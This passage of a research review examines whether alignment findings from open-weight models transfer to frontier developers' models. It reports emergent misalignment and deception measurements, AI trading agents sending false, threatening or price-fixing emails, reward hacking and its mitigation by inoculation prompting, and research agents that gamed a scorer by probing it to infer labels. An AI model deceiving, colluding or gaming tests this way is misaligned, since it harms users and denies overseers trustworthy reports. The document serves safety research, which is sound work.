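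### Other training data and EMERGE's results

Insecure code is a weak way of causing emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The same exact method gives an interval of 74% to 100% for 12 out of 12. Part of this is ordinary learning, since many of the test sentences concern people's safety, which a model trained to give dangerous medical advice has been taught to disregard. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar contrast from Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data.

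EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, deals with the overlap by removing test items that share a subject with the training data. It has 3,202 items on eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, the group measures how often a model misbehaves before fine-tuning, $r$, and after it, $r'$, and divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

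$$\text{shift}=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

For example, Ministral-3-14B's rate of discrimination rose from 10% to an average of 73%, a shift of 0.70. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that every answer the benchmark counts became misaligned. The table averages the results over all 13 fine-tuning datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) |
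|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Seven of the eight models became more misaligned, and the exception is the Qwen model that the adapters may not have reached properly. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the prompts are not the cause. Some of Ministral's high score may come from lost ability rather than misalignment, because a less capable model gives more wrong answers on the hallucination items. Gemma-4-31B's deception score also needs careful interpretation, because the model already failed 70% of those items before fine-tuning. The average rise of 12 percentage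 points was over two-fifths of the largest rise possible.

Size explains little here. Tripling Gemma 3 from 4 to 12 billion parameters changed the average shift by 0.003, and Qwen3-32B had a smaller shift than Qwen3-8B. The differences between families are larger. For example, Ministral-3-14B's shift is more than twice that of the similarly sized Gemma-3-12B. But there is only one Mistral model and one Llama model, so their results may be specific to those releases rather than typical of their families. The two newest models have the lowest scores, which could mean that developers' recent training makes models more resistant, but this is a guess based on only two models, one of them doubtful.

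Schreiber and Goldstein found an uncommon effect that grows with model size, while Domingues and colleagues found a common one that does not. Differences in training data explain most of this apparent conflict. Only one of EMERGE's 13 datasets is insecure code, and the models trained on it had a rate of misaligned answers to the eight original questions that rounded to zero at two decimal places. All eight models have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so Schreiber and Goldstein would have predicted this result. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which appears in both studies, showed no consistent effect after training on insecure code but had the second-highest average shift across EMERGE's 13 datasets.

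The choice of test also matters. On EMERGE's own items, insecure code did have some effect, including an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination that the eight original questions did not detect at all. A report that the effect is absent can therefore mean that the model has not changed, or that it has changed in a way the questions don't cover.

Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training in the code format produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than training in the advice format. They suggest that code has a weaker effect because most test questions ask for advice or opinion, and so resemble the advice data more closely.

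Studies still disagree about small models and insecure code. Li and colleagues trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, and their average answer to ordinary chat prompts scored 27.7 on a 100-point scale of evilness. That comparison has no secure-code version, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from the code being insecure. Drake and Eberstadt's 3.4% for Qwen2.5-32B is also small but not zero. These results make a sharp threshold at 200 billion parameters unlikely, though the effect may well be weaker and less reliable below that size.

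The evidence on size with other training data is still contradictory. Chua and colleagues reported far more misalignment from medical data in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B (about 42% against 0–9%), but EMERGE ranks the two models the other way round. Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models, whereas in EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues switched reasoning off and averaged over many datasets. EMERGE's confidence intervals for the two models do not overlap, but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. With one seed per run, a difference of 0.04 between two models could be due to chance in training.

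### Features inside models from different families

A finding about a model's internals is harder to repeat in another model than a finding about its behaviour. The hundredth number in a direction extracted from Llama has no connection with the hundredth number in one from Gemma, so researchers usually can't copy a direction from one family to another. They can repeat the procedure and check whether the same relationship appears.

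Li and colleagues repeated an emergent misalignment experiment across 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering Qwen, Gemma and Olmo. For each combination, they ran the original model on the training data and averaged its activations to find the centre of the data. They then measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from that centre, fine-tuned the model, and scored its answers to the same prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

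The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable the answer to a single prompt is. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise. For each combination, they also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though they found the pattern in many layers. The consistency across families is more impressive than the size of the correlation. The next table shows the correlation for four models on an unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts, and compares fine-tuning on insecure code with instructing the original model to act evil.

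| Model | After fine-tuning on insecure code | After an instruction to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The fine-tuning result holds in all three families, but the instruction result does not, so testing only one family can be badly misleading. A group working only on Olmo would have concluded that fine-tuning and instructions produce the same pattern, while one working only on Gemma would have concluded that they produce opposite patterns.

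Even within one model, a misalignment direction is less general than this relationship. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. A researcher who wants to compare misalignment directions in Llama and Qwen should therefore train both on the same data, because a difference caused by the datasets could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between the families.

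### Response diversity and trading agents

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. This matters for safety because one way to detect a made-up answer is to check whether repeated answers differ, which can't work if they are all the same. Liu asked each model 200 factual questions, ten times each, and counted the questions on which all ten answers were essentially the same, judged by overlapping pairs of letters. The share was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B.

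The three models differ in size as well as family, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between DeepSeek and Llama. Size alone doesn't explain the results well, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral repeated itself less than the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Post-training is a better candidate explanation, because the base version of Qwen3-14B gave uniform answers to 1.0% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the instruct version.

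Liu also tested two models that outside groups had built on Mistral and Llama weights. Zephyr, based on Mistral, had a rate of 4.0%, and Tulu 3, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had 0.5%. This reverses the order found in the developers' own instruct models, where Llama repeated itself more than Mistral. The percentages are small (Tulu's is a single question out of 200), but they suggest that the behaviour depends on who did the later training and how, rather than on whether the model is a Llama or a Mistral. The measurements are also inconsistent. In a test on 50 questions, allowing answers of 200 tokens instead of 40 cut the rate from 32% to 8%, yet Liu reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on a larger set.

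When AI agents traded with one another, misconduct depended more on the situation than on the model's ability. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation where models run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and email one another. They classified 2,583 emails from 13 leading models and found that about 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at price-fixing. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs. Models that earned more when running a business alone were neither more nor less likely to write them.

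An agent that had just received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one back, and an agent running out of stock had 1.58 times the usual odds. Starting from a rate of 12.6%, the first increase would mean roughly 19%. A model's rate therefore depends partly on its competitors. There were 79 agent-runs for 13 models, about six each, and the line-up changed between rounds, so a simple ranking of families would mix their own tendencies with those of their opponents. A fair comparison of families in such a setting would give each the same opponents and starting stock.

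### A design for a small budget

The number of seeds is the easiest thing to economise on and often the wrong one. Eleven of Schreiber and Goldstein's models have results for two seeds, and the gaps between them imply a standard deviation of about 0.53 points from one training run to the next. With $n$ seeds per model, the smallest difference between two models that stands out from this noise is roughly

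$$1.96\times0.53\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

With one seed that is 1.5 points, more than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. It falls to 1.0 with two seeds, 0.85 with three and 0.66 with five. Three seeds is a reasonable minimum, because each further seed lowers it by less. The standard deviation will differ in other experiments, so a group should first train one model several times to estimate the standard deviation in its own experiment.

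Each seed requires two training runs, one on the harmful data and one on a harmless equivalent. The table counts both.

| Design | Training runs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One model, five seeds | 10 | The effect occurs in this model with these data |
| One family, three sizes, three seeds | 18 | The effect changes with size in this family |
| Three families, one size, three seeds | 18 | The effect occurs, or differs, in these families at this size |
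| Two families, two sizes, three seeds | 24 | Size has the same or a different influence in these two families |
| Three families, two sizes, three seeds | 36 | The same comparison, with less risk that one unusual family decides it |

Three families at two sizes is the best value for most groups. Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) are all dense models that fit on one 80 GB GPU when trained with adapters. Olmo's public training data would help explain any disagreement in the results. A group with a whole server could instead compare Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters with Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion. Those sizes match closely and cover a wider range, but with only two families, a disagreement would not show which one is unusual.

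The models should be either all instruct versions or all base versions, and the data and test questions should stay the same throughout. For emergent misalignment, medical or financial advice is a better choice than insecure code, which may have no measurable effect on models this small. A group that can afford only 18 runs should vary either family or size, depending on its research question. It needs the three families to find out whether an effect is specific to Qwen, or three sizes of one family if it expects the effect to grow with scale.

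Testing a few models cannot support a claim about language models in general. If an effect appears in all three families tested, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of families that have it still starts at 29%, so the paper's abstract should name the families. A failure to find the effect can be more informative than a success, because one family without it disproves a universal claim. But that family's interval must be narrow enough to exclude an effect of the size found elsewhere, and gpt-oss-20b's result does not meet that standard.

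## Testing an open-weight result in a leading developer's model

If a method works in Qwen, Gemma and Olmo at two sizes each, that is good evidence that it works in open models of those sizes. But Claude and GPT differ from all three families in ways that could matter, and testing a fourth open family would probably not make up for those differences.

Size is the most obvious difference. Few outside groups retrain models above 70 billion parameters, and some effects, possibly including emergent misalignment from insecure code, grow with size. Leading developers also do a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can weaken or overwrite what the model learned in an earlier stage.

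Safety training differs too. In *Import AI 454*, Clark summarises an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored substantially higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on misaligned behaviour, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and some of the evaluators came from its fellowship programme, so they are not neutral about Claude. A method that reduces such behaviour in an open model can achieve less in a closed model that already shows little of it.

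Outsiders can prompt closed models and fine-tune a few of them, but only the developers can run tests that involve adding documents midway through GPT's training or rerunning Anthropic's reinforcement learning with one step changed.

### OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about AI, including stories in which AI deceives people or seizes power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model behave like the AI it describes. To control the training data, they pretrained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models instead of using Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek or any other family discussed so far. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. For later training, they used Olmo 3's public data.

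The group compared four versions of a model. It trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. It trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. Each version then answered thousands of questions that described a scenario and offered two actions. The questions came in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first set only.

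| What the model read | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues trained their base models identically to answer requests, then tested them with a system prompt that asked for good behaviour. The model whose pretraining data included text about aligned AIs made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. They did no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and their models were too weak to test as agents that use tools.

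In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The procedure had three steps:

1. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs and a second copy on 230,000 about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage.
2. All three copies went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training, which might have hidden or exaggerated the effect.
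3. OpenAI compared the copies on the original questions and on two groups of more realistic tests.

| Tests | Examples | Aligned documents compared with misaligned ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original multiple-choice questions | Deception, power-seeking | Better, by less than in the first study |
| Seven chat tests | Deceiving users, blackmail | Similar on five, better on one, worse on one |
| Agent tests | Secretly breaking rules, cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

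On the original questions, the finding transferred to the larger model in a weaker form. The effect mostly disappeared on tests that Tice and colleagues never ran, but their own models might have shown no effect on those tests either. Only the multiple-choice comparison changes the model while keeping the test the same, so the results don't justify concluding that the finding failed to transfer.

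The experiments differed in several ways besides model size. Tice and colleagues trained their main models on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents spread throughout training, while OpenAI used 340 million in one block, about 6% as many. OpenAI concedes that this may not have been enough. But the smaller amount probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from 500 million tokens added at the end of pretraining.

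Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. On six of the seven chat tests, OpenAI's models became better aligned as reinforcement learning went on, whichever documents they had been trained on. OpenAI judges that reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents on every test far from the original questions. If that is right, open models that have had little reinforcement learning are poorly suited to testing any method applied before it.

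Oddly, in both studies, training on documents about misbehaving AIs sometimes left the final model better behaved. In the first study, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices after further training than the model trained only on ordinary text. In OpenAI's study, models trained on either kind of document had chat scores at least as high as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on accounts of alignment failures may help a model learn good behaviour faster later.

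The test is better evidence about a leading developer's training methods than about its best models. The original o4-mini came out in April 2025, and OpenAI had much stronger models by the time it published the results.

Anthropic had more success with a related method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic says it aligns Claude partly by training on documents that fit its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. It also reports that documents written by a language model in the style of ordinary pretraining text improved alignment, and that the improvement survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used only fictional scenarios, and it lists documents about a model's own rules as something still to try. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say whether "alignment midtraining" transfers unless the documents are specified. Neither account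 establishes that Anthropic took the idea from Tice and colleagues.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label examples and training a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{student}}-S_{\text{teacher}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}}-S_{\text{teacher}}}$$

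Here $S_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's score, $S_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and $S_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

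The group also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its own data on which chat answers are more helpful. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tested on Claude. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the summary for a general audience, calls it the agents' most effective method. The technical report identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78. The technical report is more likely to be right because it describes the method and explains why it failed. If so, nobody has published a test on Claude of the most effective method, which had a PGR of 0.97.

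The method behind the 0.78 result is meant to correct the teacher's mistakes. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's preference between the two answers. It trains the student on the corrected labels, then repeats the correction using the trained student's predictions. On Anthropic's data, the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

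A method can overfit to a dataset by exploiting regularities in its examples. In the mathematics data, for example, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. A method can also overfit to a model by relying on something that model happens to do well. The Sonnet 4 test can't separate these two kinds of overfitting, because it changed the model and the data together.

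| Student | Public chat data | Anthropic's own chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | PGR of 0.78 | No published result |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No published result | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

Wen and colleagues kept the Qwen models but changed the data, applying two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding and allowing new settings but no new components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much less accurate on coding. So at least part of what the agents found depended on the data, or on how well this particular student could judge them. No published test has used the original data with a student from another model family.

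An outside group could run that test, since the code and datasets are public. The group would try the same methods on the same chat data with a pair of Llama or Olmo models, and on new chat data with the original Qwen pair. If the methods worked in the first case but failed in the second, the dataset would be the likelier problem. The reverse would suggest that the problem was Qwen. Either result would make a null result in Claude easier to interpret, and the test wouldn't require access to Claude.

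Overfitting to the test questions is a separate problem. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could try many random seeds and keep the one that happened to score best. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the reported 0.97 is probably still somewhat too high.

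### Ten alignment failures in small open models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Microsoft Phi families. For each problem, the researchers chose one target model that had plenty of room to improve.

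The agents' methods improved scores on the benchmarks the agents were working on, and for all ten problems the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark they had never seen. The researchers then ran one of the best methods for each problem on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. This is better evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong study offered, but it covers only a small increase in model size, since even 4.7 times 7 billion parameters is only about 33 billion.

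The methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which might put a developer off. The study's capability check did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Anthropic reports that after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 started a new search instead of reusing the methods from the small models, and it could create only training data, not new training methods. The experiment therefore supports the search procedure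 but does not show whether a particular fix found in Gemma-2-2B would work in Opus.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Given OpenAI's experience with midtraining, a developer would most want to see that test.

### Inoculation prompting in Claude's training

Inoculation prompting is the clearest example of a method that went from open weights to a leading developer's production training. It deals with training data that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together, such as programming answers that pass the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. The researcher adds a request for the bad habit to every training prompt, for example "Your code should only work on the provided test case". After training, the model shows much less of the habit when users' prompts don't contain the request. This is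 probably because a model that already cheats when asked has little to learn from examples of cheating on request, so training changes its normal behaviour less.

Two groups published inoculation prompting at the same time in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked almost entirely with small open-weight models in *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who proposed the name and gave their paper the same main title, ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

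| Study | Models | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B base, Mixtral Instruct | Code written only to pass the visible test |
| Wichers and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews |
| Wichers and colleagues | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer |
| Wichers and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B base | Harassing replies |
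| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-32B | Emergent misalignment |

Tan and colleagues also directly compared a closed and an open model, which is rare. They trained GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt that asked for Spanish. Both models learned to use capitals while still answering in English, but the prompt also made GPT-4.1, though not Qwen, learn the capitals less strongly. A group that tested only Qwen would have missed this side effect.

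Neither group tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a leading developer would most need it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers then applied it to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 states that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings" during that model's training, and it links to Wichers and colleagues' account of the method. Africa and Holmes add that Anthropic used it as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

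This counts as uptake because Anthropic changed how it trained a model, but it is weaker evidence that an outside group can get a developer to make such a change. The team behind the open-weight experiments included Anthropic fellows and two Anthropic employees, so people at Anthropic already knew the method. Tan and colleagues came from universities, a nonprofit and the UK AI Security Institute and listed no one from Anthropic, but their main evidence came from a closed model. Open weights made the early experiments inexpensive, but Anthropic still had to run the reinforcement learning test itself.

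It is uncertain how much the method helped Claude. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had far more reinforcement learning than earlier models but did not show significantly more reward hacking, except for some over-eager behaviour when operating a computer. But Anthropic had also introduced other measures, including tools to find tasks whose instructions and rewards did not match. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection during reinforcement learning.

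Later work has found that the bad behavior can return when the model is given the prompt that asked for it in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. Africa and Holmes tested three newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, using a variant of the method that mixes in clean examples. In the informative cases, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned when the training prompt was used again.

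The proposed remedy is to replace the English request with a new token that users cannot type, and to delete that token before release. On a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, this cut the rate from 32% to 0.1%. It did not work for sycophancy or harassment, and on Olmo it also removed some of the behaviour the developers wanted to keep.

Outsiders can partly test whether Claude has the same weakness, because anyone can send Claude a prompt that asks for reward hacking. But they would have to guess the wording Anthropic used in training, and a failure to trigger the behaviour might only mean they guessed wrong.

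### Whether distillation makes followers better stand-ins

Open models might resemble leading ones more closely if they were trained on the leading models' outputs, a practice called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters quotes one American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have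 narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

Even if the accusation is entirely correct, it doesn't specify which outputs were used to train which model. A student model learns from the text it is trained on, so if Alibaba had trained Qwen on Claude's solutions to programming problems, Qwen might copy Claude's coding habits but not its response to a threat of replacement. The student also keeps its own pretraining and architecture, so its internals need not resemble Claude's.

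Some traits can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences. A student model trained on those sequences picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to it. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. Qwen and Claude have different base models, so hidden traits should not pass between them this way, although Qwen could still imitate visible traits in Claude's answers.

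Two other comparisons suggest that distillation passes on abilities more readily than alignment. The Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 gave far fewer false answers on censored topics than R1 did. In the evaluation that Clark summarises, Kimi K2.5 came fairly close to the leading American models in dangerous biology and computer security, but differed most from them in alignment. That evaluation is only weak evidence about distillation, because it didn't establish whether Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's or GPT's outputs. Whatever the reason for the difference, it is better evidence against treating Kimi as a substitute for Claude in alignment research.

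Distillation may also make agreement among open models less informative. If Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi all learned the same way of refusing requests by training on one American model's outputs, finding it in all three would count as one observation rather than three. The American model would probably refuse in the same way, but an outsider who doesn't know the training data cannot tell whether the behaviour was copied or each developer produced it separately.

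A group could study this directly with models it controls. It would fine-tune an Olmo model to have a known flaw, then train a Qwen model on the Olmo model's answers to mathematics problems. It would then check whether the Qwen model has the flaw, and whether a probe that detects the flaw in the Olmo model also works on the Qwen model. Repeating the experiment with answers to ordinary chat requests would show how much the results depend on the kind of output used for training.

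### Why these cases give no transfer rate

The published tests don't show how often open-weight findings hold in leading models, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which findings to test. They presumably picked ones they thought promising or easy to fit into their existing training. OpenAI, for example, tested midtraining rather than pretraining partly because developers would be more likely to adopt it. Findings that nobody at a leading developer considered worth a training run are missing from the published tests.

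The companies also decide what to publish. Wen and colleagues say that researchers usually publish only their final successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed, which would make transfer look more common than it is. The opposite bias could also occur, since a company might keep a successful training method secret for commercial reasons and publish a failure that does it no harm. OpenAI described its midtraining results as "early negative results", and Anthropic published the Sonnet 4 failure alongside a success on Qwen, so both companies sometimes report failures, but outsiders don't know how many others there were.

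Measuring how often open-weight findings transfer to a leading developer's model would require fixing a list of findings before anyone ran the tests and publishing a result for each. A developer could agree on the list with a few outside groups without releasing any weights. It would first run each original test unchanged on its own model, once before reinforcement learning and once after, and then move on to more realistic tests. OpenAI's experiment came close to this design. A developer that used the design for ten findings would reveal more about transfer than all the cases published so far.

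## Whether results reach Meta and the Chinese developers

A flaw in Qwen matters to Alibaba whether or not Claude shares it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot could therefore use outside research on their own models without anyone first testing whether it transfers to other models. It is hard to find out whether they do, because a developer can read a paper and change how it trains its next model without disclosing it.

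### Four steps from finding to effect

Whether a developer has used a finding is easier to judge in four steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The developer receives the finding, acknowledges it, and changes something because of it, and the change then has the intended effect.

| Step | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Received | A dated reply, or an employee among a paper's authors | The paper is public and other academics cite it |
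| Acknowledged | A reply, release note or technical report that names the finding | A general statement that the developer welcomes feedback |
| Changed | A description of new training data, a new method or a new test, with the finding as the reason | A newer model that behaves better |
| Had the intended effect | The original test and a fresh version of it, on the old and new models | The developer's own score on the published test questions |

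A developer can skip the second step by acting on a finding without replying to the researcher. If Alibaba quietly fixed a flaw after reading about it, that would be uptake, though outsiders could seldom confirm it. A company that replies that it considers the behaviour harmless has completed the second step even if it refuses to change anything, since it has at least read the finding and the researcher can answer its reasons. Silence could mean that the message never arrived, that nobody agreed with it, or that the company is working on a fix.

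The last step is easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone can keep the old and new versions of Qwen and, years later, run the same test on both, which is no longer possible with GPT-3.5. The third step is harder to check, since outsiders can measure how Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen3 but cannot see what Alibaba changed in the training data.

### Ways to reach a developer

Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they publish it, and many companies pay for such reports through a bug bounty. This works poorly for alignment findings. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no public bug bounty at Alibaba or DeepSeek. Meta has run one for its AI since 2023, with rewards of $500 to $30,000, but the index describes the programme's scope inconsistently. The summary lists catastrophic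 risks as covered, while the detailed entry limits the programme to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. The detailed entry is more credible because it links to Meta's own rules. If it is right, a researcher who discovered that a Meta model deceives its users would not qualify for a reward.

Warning a developer privately before publication also achieves less when the model's weights are open. If researchers warn OpenAI, it has time to fix the model it hosts for all its users. Moonshot cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, so a warning mainly gives it time to prepare a reply and alter its next release. A warning is still worth sending, because a dated message with a reply is the simplest proof of the first two steps.

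Personal contacts may work better than a general address. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and described the trip to Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. The trip took a few months of networking to arrange, and Lambert returned with contact details for several researchers, who now answer informal messages. The companies wanted to look good to Western audiences, and their communications staff sat in on the meetings. A doctoral student with an awkward result can't count on the same welcome. DeepSeek was the only company the group failed to visit. Chinese researchers struggle to get American visas, so most visits are to China. Outside researchers also lose contacts when people change jobs, as Lin Junyang, one of Qwen's best-known researchers, did.

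Joint work gives clearer evidence that results reach a developer. Yan, Li and colleagues traced memorised test answers inside Qwen2.5-Math in a January 2026 paper, and two of these researchers work at Alibaba. At least two employees therefore knew that Qwen had memorised parts of a standard mathematics test. The paper doesn't show whether the people who choose Qwen's training data also knew or cared. Testing Qwen3 wouldn't settle this, because Alibaba released it before the random-reward experiments appeared. An outside group could run the truncated-question test on base models that Alibaba has released since then. If the memorisation had gone, Alibaba might have acted on the findings, but the test would not establish the reason.

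Chinese companies could learn of outside findings through hiring more easily than American companies could. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (May 2026), Lambert reports that many of the main contributors to Chinese models are still students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. A student who has worked on emergent misalignment at university could bring the test for it to a developer. This is plausible, but Lambert gives no example of an alignment finding reaching a company this way.

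Qwen-Scope, Alibaba's own set of sparse autoencoders, is good evidence that interpretability tools and research reach the company, but it doesn't show that anyone there has changed a Qwen model because of what they learned from a feature. Developers may be more likely to adopt a test set than a tool or a training method, since they can add it to their routine checks without altering the model or agreeing with the paper's conclusions. That would count as uptake under the definition used here.

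Papers also reach these companies, at least when the papers concern capability. Lambert told Shao that other Chinese developers test the ideas in DeepSeek's reports and find that some do not improve their own models. An alignment group can prepare for such tests by trying its method on a recent model from the developer's own family, publishing the code, and reporting any loss of ability the method causes. If the developer later cites the paper in a technical report, a citation beside a training step is far better evidence of influence than one in a list of related work.

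### Outside evaluations of Moonshot's models

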